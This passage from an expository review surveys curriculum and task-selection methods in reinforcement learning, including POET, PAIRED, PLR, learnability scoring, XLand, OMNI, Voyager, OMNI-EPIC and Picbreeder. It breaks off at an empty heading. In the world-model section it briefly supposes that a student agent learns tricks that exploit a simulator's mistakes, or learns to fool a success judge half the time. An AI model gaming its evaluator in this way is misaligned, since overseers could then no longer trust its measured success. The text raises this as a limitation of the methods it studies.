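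Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, try to fill these gaps with a language model's general knowledge. Their learner is an ordinary reinforcement learning agent in Craftax, a game of survival and crafting, with 256 goals described in words. Before training begins, a language model judges which goals would help with which others, and which skills would suggest that the agent is ready for a new goal. The program then scores each goal roughly as follows:

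priority = recent progress × (importance + α × expected benefit to other goals)

The constant α sets how much the benefit to other goals counts. Where the agent has little or no success yet, the program uses the estimate of whether the agent is ready instead of recent progress. It still picks some goals at random.

In the first experiment, only one goal mattered and the others were available for practice. These are the average success rates at the end of training, over five runs:

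| Target goal | Learning progress alone | With the language model's judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 2% | 44% |
| Collect 64 wood | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 79% |

On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, both methods finished at a similar level, but the agent helped by the language model learned faster. Agents that practised only the target never succeeded at any of the four.

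These gains make learning progress look weaker than it is, because the version used for comparison counted progress only on the target goal. It could not favour collecting 32 wood as practice for collecting 64. When all 256 goals mattered equally, the two methods ended up level for an agent limited to the game's basic actions. For an agent that could reuse skills it had learned, the language model's judgements raised the average success rate from 25.5 to 31.3 per cent.

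General knowledge can therefore partly make up for missing evidence about untried tasks, especially when skills build on one another. But Pappalardo and colleagues queried the language model only before training, about a fixed list of goals in a game whose logic resembles things people have often written about. For an untried task unlike anything in the model's training data, the program would have neither a record of past progress nor reliable advice from the model.

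## Regret and learnability as criteria for choosing tasks

Measuring learning progress on a task requires a record of past attempts, which a new task does not have. Other methods score a task by the agent's regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible result, or by how often it succeeds. These scores need only a few test runs, so they can be used to judge a newly generated maze.

These methods treat exploration across environments as an exchange between a student, the agent that learns, and a teacher, which proposes the student's tasks. The teacher may be a neural network or just a short program that sorts a list. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes a setup in which developers supply an environment with adjustable settings, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and the teacher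 chooses them. Researchers call this approach unsupervised environment design, and each combination of settings a level.

### Three requirements for a useful task

Jiang and colleagues argue that the teacher should favour tasks that meet three requirements:

1. **Room to improve.** The student does not yet fully succeed at the task.
2. **Ability to improve.** The student can learn to do better at it efficiently.
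3. **Consistency.** The solution does not conflict with the solutions to other tasks.

The first two requirements exclude tasks where learning levels off because the robot has already mastered them or because they are hopelessly hard. The third is not met if a red door leads to the exit in one maze and to a trap in another, and the robot cannot tell which maze it is in. Practice in either maze then makes the robot worse at the other.

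### POET

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that invents obstacle courses while it trains neural networks to cross them. POET keeps a list of pairs, each with one course and one network that controls a simulated two-legged walker. The courses vary in ground roughness, stump height, gap width, and the height and number of steps. A walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 for falling. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the end with at least 230 points.

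The list starts with flat ground and an untrained network. POET then repeats three operations:

1. **Create courses.** It copies courses on which the walker scores at least 200 and changes some of their settings. It discards a new course if the walker assigned to it scores below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy), and gives priority to the most novel of the rest.
2. **Train.** Each network practises on its own course.
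3. **Transfer.** POET tests networks on one another's courses. If a network from elsewhere does better than the course's own, it takes over.

When the list is full, which in the main experiment meant 20 pairs, the oldest pairs drop out.

Transferring a walker to a harder course can unexpectedly lead to better walking on an easier one. In one run, the walker on flat ground learned to move in a crouch. POET copied it to a course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. A copy of the standing walker then replaced the crouching one on the flat ground and eventually scored 349, while the crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

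To test whether the invented courses were necessary, Wang and colleagues trained new networks from scratch on each of five courses that POET had created and solved. They used the same learning algorithm and made five attempts per course.

| Course | Best score from direct training (230 needed) |
|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Rough ground | 39.6 |
| High stumps | 13.6 |
| Very large downward steps | 24.0 |
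| Rough ground with gaps and stumps | 19.2 |

The directly trained walkers typically stopped at the first serious obstacle, since there was a 100-point penalty for falling but none for standing still.

A stronger baseline for POET trained one network on a series of courses that gradually approached the target. This often solved the easiest group of targets but fell well short of solving the harder ones. POET also depended on transfer, as three runs without it solved none of the courses in the hardest group.

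These comparisons favour POET in two ways. Wang and colleagues chose the targets from courses that POET had already solved, and they acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee reaching a target set in advance. The competing method also received only as much training as POET had spent on the target and its direct ancestors, which leaves out the training POET spent on all its other pairs. A full POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores, enough computation for many attempts along different routes. The results are good evidence that a single planned route can miss necessary stepping stones, but they do not show that POET is an efficient way to solve a particular course.

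POET's difficulty filter also relies on thresholds that people chose for this walker. Dennis and colleagues object that generating and testing many environments and then discarding most of them wastes computation. They propose a score that needs no such thresholds.

### Regret as the teacher's reward

Regret is the gap between the best achievable score on a task and the score the student gets:

regret = best achievable return − student's return

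Suppose a teacher can choose among three mazes.

| Maze | Best achievable return | Student's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered maze | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Winding maze | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Maze with its exit walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A teacher that picks mazes at random spends two thirds of the training on mazes the student can't learn from. A teacher rewarded for the student's failure picks the unsolvable maze, while one rewarded for the student's regret picks the winding maze.

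When the teacher gains exactly the regret that the student loses, the two are playing a zero-sum game. The game is in equilibrium when neither could do better by changing its own strategy alone. At that point the student follows the minimax-regret policy:

π* = argmin over π of max over θ of [ U(π_θ, θ) − U(π, θ) ]

Here θ is a level, U is the return on that level, π is the student's policy, and π_θ is the best policy for the level. The teacher looks for the level where the student's regret is greatest, and the student looks for the policy that minimizes this greatest regret.

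Dennis and colleagues prove that the minimax-regret policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, provided that some single policy can do so and that success and failure earn clearly different rewards. Training on random levels gives no such guarantee, since a student can do well on average and still fail on a rare type of maze. But the proof applies only at equilibrium, which networks that learn against each other may never reach.

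### Estimating regret with two students

Calculating regret requires the best achievable return, which is usually unknown. PAIRED, the method that Dennis and colleagues propose, estimates it with a second student. The protagonist is the student that the developers want to train, and the antagonist attempts the same levels. After several episodes each, the program calculates

estimated regret = antagonist's best return − protagonist's average return

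If the antagonist's returns are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6 and the protagonist's are 0, 0.4 and 0.2, the regret estimate is the antagonist's highest return minus the protagonist's average, or 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Training rewards the teacher and the antagonist for raising this number and the protagonist for lowering it. If a maze has no way out, both students get 0, so the teacher gets no reward for building it.

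The teacher's objective also favors easy mazes at first. Because of discounting, a short route earns more reward than a long one, so the regret estimate is highest for the easiest maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist does not. Once the protagonist can solve such mazes, the teacher has to build harder ones.

Dennis and colleagues trained students in this way and then tested them on mazes that people had designed. These are the success rates on two of the hardest, over five training runs with ten attempts each:

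| How the teacher chose levels | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated regret (PAIRED) | 40% | 18% |
| Lowest return for the student | 10% | 0% |
| At random | 0% | 0% |

PAIRED had a clear advantage on the hard mazes, although its students still failed most of the time. The methods differed much less on simple layouts.

The estimate is too low when a task is solvable but neither student can solve it yet. For example, if the best possible return in a maze is 0.8 but neither student has found the exit, the estimated regret is 0, so the teacher gets no reward for choosing that maze. Training is also difficult because the three networks' rewards depend on one another. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reports that several changes, including a bonus for varied choices, made PAIRED perform about as well as simpler methods that store and reuse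 levels.

### Replaying and editing levels

The best known of those simpler methods is Prioritized Level Replay, or PLR, which has no teacher network. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) describes how it alternates between two steps. In the first, the program generates random levels, tests the student on them and stores those with the highest estimated regret. In the second, it trains the student on stored levels, favouring those with high estimated regret and those not used recently. A variant called Robust PLR uses the random levels only for testing and trains the student only on stored ones.

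PLR estimates regret from the student's own forecasts, so it needs no second student. Many reinforcement learning agents include a network that predicts the return they will get from their current situation. One common estimate of regret, Maximum Monte Carlo, subtracts this forecast from the highest return the student has achieved on the level and averages the difference over the episode. Another, positive value loss, averages the amounts by which results exceed the forecast, counting shortfalls as zero.

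PLR can store only what the random generator produces, and scattering walls at random rarely produces long corridors. ACCEL, the method in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), therefore also edits useful levels. It might move one wall in a stored maze and test the student on the result. If the estimated regret is high enough, ACCEL stores the new maze and can edit it again, so complicated mazes can develop through many small changes.

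Like POET, ACCEL builds new levels from old ones, but it trains a single student to handle all of them instead of a population of specialists. It also replaces POET's fixed score limits with estimated regret, and it can run on one desktop graphics processor.

### How estimated regret misleads

Rutherford and colleagues tested whether these estimates pick out the levels a student can learn from. They used JaxNav, a simulation in which a robot navigates by laser distance readings without ever seeing the whole map. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those a trained robot almost never solved to those it almost always solved, and calculated both estimates for each.

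Maximum Monte Carlo did not identify levels that the robot solved only some of the time. If anything, it gave slightly higher scores to levels the robot solved more often. Positive value loss was a little better, but it varied so much that many mastered levels also scored highly. Students trained with these estimates therefore spent much of their time on levels they could already solve.

Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the forecasts cause the problem, because a robot that sees little of its surroundings cannot predict its return well. Suppose the robot solves one maze every time for a return of 0.9, but its average forecast there is only 0.5. Maximum Monte Carlo estimates the regret as 0.4, although the true regret is 0. In another maze, the robot has never found the exit, so its best return is 0. Its forecast there is 0.1, which gives an estimate of −0.1, although the true regret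 may be 0.8. The program would choose the maze that the robot has mastered over the one it still has to learn.

Regret itself worked better than the estimates of it. In the single-robot version of JaxNav, where Rutherford and colleagues could measure regret closely, a teacher using true regret matched the best method they tested, but only after they removed all the unsolvable levels. When those levels were left in, the teacher rated them as the most useful, and the results were poor.

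### Scoring tasks by p(1 − p)

Rutherford and colleagues propose a score for task learnability that needs neither forecasts nor a second student. If the student solves a level with probability p, the score is

task learnability = p × (1 − p)

The factor 1 − p is the student's room to improve. The factor p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. It roughly measures the student's ability to improve, because a successful attempt gives the student something to reinforce.

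| Success rate p | Room to improve, 1 − p | Score, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

If success earns 1, failure earns 0 and the level is certainly solvable, the middle column is also the regret. Regret is greatest for a level the student never solves, while p(1 − p) is greatest for one it solves half the time. The formula p(1 − p) comes from earlier work by Tzannetos and colleagues, who showed that in two simple settings, choosing the task with the highest score gives the greatest expected improvement from the next training step.

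The resulting method, Sampling for Learnability, tests the student on 5,000 random levels by default and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability scores. It trains the student for 50 rounds on an equal mix of these and new random levels, then repeats the selection.

To measure robustness, Rutherford and colleagues generated 10,000 solvable levels and retested each student on the ones where it did worst. In single-robot JaxNav, every method had a similar average success rate over all the levels, but Sampling for Learnability did better on the worst ones. With four robots, it beat PLR and ACCEL, which did no better than training on random levels. In a standard set of grid mazes, most methods did about equally well on human-designed layouts, and Sampling for Learnability again did best on each student's worst random levels. Sampling for Learnability needs extra time to test levels during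 training, so where this added much time, Rutherford and colleagues gave it fewer training updates to keep the comparison fair.

This is good evidence for p(1 − p) when a student must cope with rare, difficult levels. The score has several weaknesses, though:

- **Chance.** A task decided by a coin toss has a success rate of 0.5 however much the student practises, so it gets the maximum score forever. This is the noisy television problem again. Rutherford and colleagues restrict the score to tasks without randomness that end in either success or failure.
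- **Unsolved tasks.** A level that the student has never solved scores 0, whether it is impossible or one short lesson away. Even if the true success rate is 0.1, ten test attempts will all fail about 35 per cent of the time.
- **Conflicting tasks.** Suppose two levels look identical, but the exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and a wrong turn ends the episode. A student that turns left half the time scores 0.25 on both levels, the maximum, and its regret on both is 0.5. No amount of training can reduce its regret on one without increasing it on the other.

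The last example violates the consistency requirement, which neither score measures. Rutherford and colleagues cite evidence that training can stall even when levels are chosen by exact regret, if the student cannot learn from the chosen levels.

Recent work has not settled on one score. *TRACED* (2025) keeps regret but adds the student's error in predicting what will happen next, along with "co-learnability", which reflects how practice on one task helps with others. Adding the prediction error made the levels become harder sooner, and adding co-learnability brought a further gain. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) found that existing regret estimates miss challenging levels, especially in larger environments. They propose a new estimate and a way to give the level generator more frequent feedback, which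 together consistently beat earlier methods. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead uses p(1 − p), citing Rutherford and colleagues' results.

### XLand and AdA

Most of these experiments used small mazes or simple robots. DeepMind ran the largest controlled tests of task selection in XLand, a simulated 3D world with a vast number of possible games. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built each task from a landscape, a goal for every player and the behaviour of the other players. Goals combine simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one. Hide and seek needs only two conditions: the seeker must see the hider, and the hider must avoid being seen.

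Training on a fixed distribution of these tasks did not produce a generally capable agent. Stooke and colleagues therefore kept changing which tasks the agents trained on as they improved, and each generation of agents began by imitating the one before. The final agent earned some reward on every test task that a person could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that it had not trained on. An agent can earn some reward without playing well, and this agent's behaviour was generally useful but not the best for any particular game.

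In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) added hidden rules to XLand, such as one that turned two objects into a third when they touched. A later agent, AdA, had to work out new rules as it played. It got several tries at each task and remembered earlier ones, so it could experiment first and use what it found later. On 30 new tasks designed by people, its scores rose over successive tries about as quickly as those of human players, without further training of its network.

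Bauer and colleagues varied one part of the training at a time.

| What they varied | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Curriculum | Random tasks, a simple filter or PLR | The filter and PLR were both far better than random tasks, and PLR was the best |
| Number of tasks | 200 million or 25 billion | The larger pool gave higher scores, especially with a larger network |
| Network size | 6 million to 265 million weights in the main part of the network | Larger networks did better, especially when they had more tries |
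| Complexity of tasks | Two pools of equal size | Simple tasks limited the benefit of a larger network |

The simple filter compared AdA's score with that of a player that did nothing, and rejected tasks from which AdA was unlikely to learn. Neither curriculum explicitly selected for difficulty, but both selected more complex tasks as AdA improved.

The curriculum result is strong evidence that choosing tasks by learning potential works at scale. Bauer and colleagues made these comparisons with one training run per setting, although they had seen little variation between runs. The benefit of a larger network depended on how training began. The largest network did worse than one with 23 million weights when both started from scratch, but clearly better when it began its training by imitating a smaller network.

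Hughes and colleagues put the plateau at about a month of training. Bauer and colleagues report that gains slowed at every network size, but they stopped training while every network was still improving.

AdA's main single-player run could have covered at most about 5 per cent of its pool of 25 billion tasks. The run lasted 100 billion steps and each try took at least 75, which allows at most 1.3 billion tries, even if every one was at a different task. The pool was itself only a sample from more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, so AdA did not run out of them. Apart from the size of the network, the similarity of the tasks is a more likely limit. For example, people could solve a test task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA could not. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so billions more tasks of the same kind might have helped very little.

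### Generated worlds and the limits of task settings

None of these systems could generate tasks outside the range its settings allowed. POET's courses contain only gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground, and Hughes and colleagues expect its progress to level off once its walkers can cross every possible terrain. XLand allows far more variety, but every task still consists of objects, conditions and rules that its developers supplied. A better teacher finds the useful tasks in a system's range sooner but does not widen the range, so all of these systems trained on static data generators.

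World models might offer a wider range. These neural networks learn to simulate an environment by predicting what an agent will observe after each action. Hughes and colleagues suggest combining them with learned rewards to produce an open-ended curriculum. The technology has advanced quickly. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive worlds in real time, with sound, more advanced physics and natural human movement. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) introduces a Gemini-based agent that can play and reason in 3D virtual worlds. Such an agent could in principle practise in a different generated world every day.

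A world model could include doors, tools and weather without a developer adding each one to a list of settings. But like any generative model, it remains a static data generator unless someone keeps retraining it on new data, such as data from agents in the real world. A student might also learn tricks that exploit the model's mistakes and don't work elsewhere.

Rewards are also harder to determine in a world model. XLand's program can check exactly whether a player is holding a purple sphere. A world model that produces only images and sound has no record of what the player is holding, so another model has to judge whether the student succeeded. Its mistakes would make both estimated regret and p(1 − p) less accurate. If a student learned to fool the judge half the time, the task would get the highest possible learnability score.

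Even with a perfect judge, these scores measure only how much a student could gain from a task. If a robot solves half its attempts at repairing a bicycle and half its attempts at stacking purple pyramids, p(1 − p) is the same for both tasks and gives the teacher no reason to prefer repairing the bicycle.

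## Interestingness, relevance and the attempt at a complete criterion

Once a robot has mastered a maze, a program could keep making new versions forever by moving one wall at a time. Every maze would be new and the robot could still learn from many of them, so measures of novelty, learning progress and learnability could all keep selecting them. Few people would think the thousandth version worth the training time. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware into slightly different layouts and never tries anything else.

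These tasks lack interestingness. A new thing is interesting if people would judge it worth pursuing for more than its novelty. A search can incorporate that judgement by using examples of tasks that people value or by querying a model trained on human writing.

### The three-term exploration criterion

Jiang and colleagues take the first approach. They treat each possible task as a computer program and look for the one with the highest score:

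score(m) = C(m, π) + α_D × Σ Δ_D(m, mᵢ) − Σ αₖ × Δ_G(m, mₖ)

Here m is the candidate task and π is the agent's current policy. The score has three parts:

- **Learning potential.** C(m, π) estimates how much the agent would gain from the task. It could be regret or p(1 − p), for example.
- **Diversity.** Δ_D(m, mᵢ) is the distance between the candidate and mᵢ, one of the best tasks found so far. The sum runs over a stored list of these tasks, and the weight α_D controls how much diversity counts.
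- **Grounding.** Δ_G(m, mₖ) is the distance between the candidate and mₖ, one of a set of seed tasks that people care about. Each seed task has its own weight αₖ. The minus sign penalises candidates that are far from the seed tasks.

Without grounding, a search through all possible programs would mostly produce code that doesn't run, and most of the programs that did run would be nonsense. The search also needs diversity, because after finding a few good programs it might otherwise never leave that small area.

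Suppose the stored list contains one maze, the only seed task is repairing a bicycle, and learning potential is p(1 − p), where p is the robot's success rate. The robot succeeds at three candidate tasks 50, 40 and 20 per cent of the time. The distances below are invented and range from 0 to 1.

| Candidate | Learning potential | Distance from stored maze | Distance from seed task |
|---|---|---|---|
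| Maze with one wall moved | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Stacking purple pyramids | 0.24 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Tightening a bicycle brake | 0.16 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The weights determine which task wins:

| Weights | Maze | Pyramids | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity 0, grounding 0 | **0.25** | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Diversity 0.5, grounding 0 | 0.30 | **0.69** | 0.51 |
| Diversity 0.5, grounding 0.5 | −0.10 | 0.24 | **0.46** |

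### What the formula leaves open

Jiang and colleagues do not say what the weights should be. They suggest that people could change the weights and the seed tasks while the search runs. This would be a practical way to steer the search, but much of the judgement about what is worth learning would then come from those people rather than from the formula.

The effect of a weight also depends on how many tasks are stored, because the diversity bonus is a sum over them. With 100 stored tasks at an average distance of 0.5, a weight of 0.5 gives a bonus of 25, while p(1 − p) never exceeds 0.25, so learning potential would hardly matter. Even in the small example, if the robot masters the brake, the brake's learning potential falls to 0 but its score is still 0.30, which is higher than the pyramids' score until the program adds the brake to the stored list.

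The two distances are harder to settle than the weights. Jiang and colleagues mention counting the edits that turn one program into another, or measuring distance inside a neural network trained on programs. Edit distance could be badly misleading. The programs for two mazes of the same kind might differ in hundreds of characters because each lists its maze's walls. But changing a single plus sign to a minus could reward the robot for avoiding the exit. A trained network might do better, but its measure of similarity would depend on its training data.

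The learning term also changes as the agent learns. As the robot practises tightening the brake, for example, the task's learning potential might rise from 0.16 to 0.25 and then fall to 0. A curriculum needs this, but it means nobody can rank the tasks once and reuse the list. Jiang and colleagues point out that the scores don't carry over to another agent either. This distinguishes their criterion from ordinary quality-diversity methods, in which a solution's quality does not depend on which agent is learning.

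Grounding can also be too strong, so that the search discards stepping stones that don't look like the seed tasks. A search grounded in calculating machines, for example, would have given early vacuum tubes a poor score. If the grounding is too weak, the robot stacks pyramids. The formula gives no way to find the right strength in advance.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no specific method for pursuing the criterion, but hope that stating it will help others find one. The criterion is best read as a list of what a complete one would have to include.

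### Language models as judges

Zhang and colleagues doubt that a hand-written formula can capture interestingness. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it, as happened with novelty in the maze without outer walls. People often recognise an interesting task without being able to define one, and they write constantly about what interests or bores them. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask a language model trained on that writing which tasks are interesting.

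OMNI first gives each task a weight based on the agent's recent learning progress. Given the tasks the agent does well, a language model then predicts which others people would find interesting. OMNI multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001. If one interesting task and nine boring ones show equal progress, OMNI picks the interesting one about 99 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for learning progress alone.

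The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues chose 15 interesting tasks, such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe. They added 90 boring ones that only changed a number, such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 that the agent always failed. They also tested OMNI in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, and in AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen. These are the median numbers of tasks learned over ten runs:

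| Test | Random tasks | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting tasks (of 15) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks (of 105) | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI (of 1,364) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR (no fixed number) | 0 | 2 | 13 |

OMNI's agent learned more tasks overall in Crafter even though it rarely practised the boring ones. Skipping repetitive practice evidently left more time for skills that many tasks share. Replacing the language model with a hand-built ideal judge hardly changed the results.

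The Crafter experiment shows that a language model can recognise repetition. It does not test whether the model can pick out a promising task among unfamiliar ones, because the researchers had already decided which tasks were interesting and the prompt included examples of such choices. In the kitchen environment, GPT-4 invented the tasks for OMNI, while the other methods drew from random combinations such as breaking an egg, putting a potato in the sink and slicing bread. Most of the random tasks were too hard, so OMNI may have done better there mainly because GPT-4 proposed feasible ones.

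### Tasks written by language models

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gave a language model even more control. In this Minecraft agent, GPT-4 chooses each task, writes a program to carry it out and checks whether it worked. The prompt describes the agent's surroundings, its possessions and its past successes and failures, and sets the goal of "discovering as many diverse things as possible". The agent saves working programs in a library for later use. It improves by adding to this library, while GPT-4's weights stay fixed.

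In Minecraft, Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents tested. Replacing GPT-4's choice of tasks with a random order cut the number of items by 93 per cent, but random order is a weak alternative because a player needs wooden tools before stone ones and stone ones before iron. A sequence of tasks that people designed for the game is a better comparison. It also did worse than GPT-4's choices, partly because it could not adapt to the agent's situation. However, GPT-4 had already learned a great deal about Minecraft from its training data.

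GPT-4 sometimes specified items that do not exist in the game, such as a copper sword. Its checks could also be wrong, and one did not count spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider.

OMNI-EPIC goes further by writing the environment itself. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, describe the following loop:

1. The program picks a random task from its archive and retrieves similar ones, including failures.
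2. A language model uses these to propose a new task in words.
3. A language model turns the proposal into Python code for the simulated world, the reward and a test for success.
4. A language model compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it isn't interesting.
5. A simulated robot trains on the task, starting from the network that solved the most similar earlier task.
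6. The program archives the task if the robot succeeds. If the robot fails, the language model modifies the task, and after a set number of failures the program archives it as unsolved.

In one run, the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, so the system combined the two. After the robot failed to push a box across a moving platform, later platform tasks did not include the box.

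Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with one version that had no archive and another that had no judgement of interestingness. Both reduced versions produced less varied tasks, but in this test the researchers assumed that the robot solved every task. In shorter runs with real training, the full system also created more tasks that were solvable, suitably difficult and interesting. However, the researchers used a language model to judge whether tasks were interesting, so the full system, which includes a similar judge, was likely to score higher. The first result is better evidence because the researchers measured how widely the tasks' descriptions and code were spread, without judging whether the tasks were interesting.

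The success tests were also unreliable. The 50 participants in one study agreed with them 72.7 per cent of the time. OMNI-EPIC could write code for only one physics simulator, so its range of tasks was vast but limited. Because it trained a separate network for each task, the experiment does not show that any one agent became more general.

### Picbreeder

Picbreeder, a website that ran until about 2016, is the best-known example of people exploring without a shared goal. A user saw a set of images, clicked on the ones they liked, and got a new set of mutated versions (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011, *Picbreeder*). They could repeat this for as long as they wanted and then publish the result. Anyone else could then branch from it, continuing to evolve that image instead of starting from scratch.

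A small neural network drew each image by calculating the brightness of every point from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. NEAT, the algorithm from the novelty search experiments, evolved these networks, and the images grew more complex over the generations. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the vast majority of images such networks can draw are uninterpretable blobs, yet Picbreeder's users found thousands of interesting ones.

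Some of the discoveries were accidents. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes how Kenneth Stanley, one of the site's creators, was evolving an image that looked like an alien's face when its eyes moved down and began to look like the wheels of a car. This gave Stanley the idea for novelty search.

In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested whether a computer could find Picbreeder images again with those images as targets. They used the same kind of network and the same evolutionary algorithm as Picbreeder, but replaced the users' choices with a score for how closely each image matched the target. They ran the search 20 times per target, for up to 30,000 generations each, with a population of 150 images instead of Picbreeder's 15.

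| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that succeeded | Average generations when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 of 20 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 | – |

The skull's ancestors on Picbreeder included images that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Users chose them because they were appealing in themselves, but a search that scored images by their resemblance to a skull would have discarded them. Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate measure of resemblance would make this problem worse. Even when searches by resemblance succeeded, they produced networks with two to four times as much structure as the Picbreeder originals.

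The comparison favors Picbreeder because Woolley and Stanley chose the targets after people had found them. Its users could succeed by producing any interesting image, while the computer had to produce one particular skull. Woolley and Stanley admit that a person would also find it virtually impossible to evolve the skull again from scratch. The experiment therefore does not show that searching without a goal is a good way to reach a chosen goal.

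According to *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, gradient descent, the method that trains most neural networks, can reproduce the Picbreeder skull almost exactly, so the skull's discovery doesn't show that it was unreachable by aiming for it. But the network that gradient descent produces is much messier internally. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network might open the skull's mouth, while similar changes in the other network tend to distort the whole image. How a search finds a result can therefore affect how useful that result is as a starting point for the next search.

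### Replacing Picbreeder's users with AI

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its users with vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Most experiments used Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each session, the model received 100 images from the shared archive and either branched from one or started from scratch. It then chose parents for 20 generations and published one image. Other copies of the model rated published images from 1 to 5. Each run had 2,000 sessions, and each setting had six runs.

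For comparison, the team had 9,758 images that people had published on the original site, along with their ancestry. They used four measures:

- **Recall** is how closely the archive's best match for each of 1,824 object names fits that name, according to a separate neural network.
- **Visual coverage** is how widely the images are spread. The program picks 100 images that are very different from one another and measures how far out it must go from them to reach every other image.
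- **Semantic coverage** is the same measure applied to captions that a model wrote for the images.
- **Tree balance** is how evenly the family tree branches. It is low when most images descend from a few favourites.

| Setting | Recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything random | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Standard: remembers one earlier step | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
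| No memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Remembers ten steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
| Remembers the whole session | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| A quarter of choices random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |

Agents with no memory published many duplicates. Remembering one step helped a great deal, but remembering ten made the results worse, and several of those archives filled with near-identical images of soda cans seen from above. Remembering the whole session restored most of the variety, but the prompt in that setting also told agents to explain how their image differed from earlier ones, so the improvement may have come from the instruction rather than the memory.

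In the standard setting, archives contained dozens of slight variations on the same fox or fishbone. Making a quarter of the choices random increased variety without reducing recall, but larger shares made the images less recognisable. Random choices did little to balance the family tree, because the agents still chose which published images to branch from and kept returning to the same ones.

Earle and colleagues varied the number of "agents", creating each one by adding a personality trait to the prompt. With only 10 traits, each agent tended to stay in its own part of the archive. One trait, a search for the red of terracotta clay, led to many almost identical red squares. With 1,000 traits, an agent rarely saw images that suited its taste, so it had to build on other agents' work. Variety rose sharply, and semantic coverage slightly exceeded that of the human archive.

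That last result does not mean the agents matched people, because between 10 and 20 per cent of the images in these archives were noisy patterns that nobody could interpret. Earle and colleagues suspect that these work like adversarial images, which make a network detect things that people can't see. The noisy images can increase semantic coverage because their captions vary widely. Even the random archive nearly equalled the standard one on both measures of coverage, so neither measure reliably reflects meaningful variety.

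The images' family trees suggest a clearer difference between people and agents. In one human lineage, a face became an eye, then a frog, then a car. The agents reached a similar car from an abstract bird that turned into a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament. Sakana AI, the company behind much of the work, concludes in *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* that people are better than the agents at noticing a lucky accident, refining it and then making a larger leap.

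The agents had less freedom than Picbreeder's users, however. Their prompt included the instruction to "evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects", a goal that human users never had and that may have made the agents more conservative. Their sessions also had a fixed length, because agents that could publish at any time did so almost immediately. Half of all human sessions lasted 11 generations or fewer, but the longest lasted 765. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, had lower recall than Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept producing mushrooms. More recent models may do better, but this result suggests that taste does not automatically improve with general ability.

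### Model judgement as a proxy for human taste

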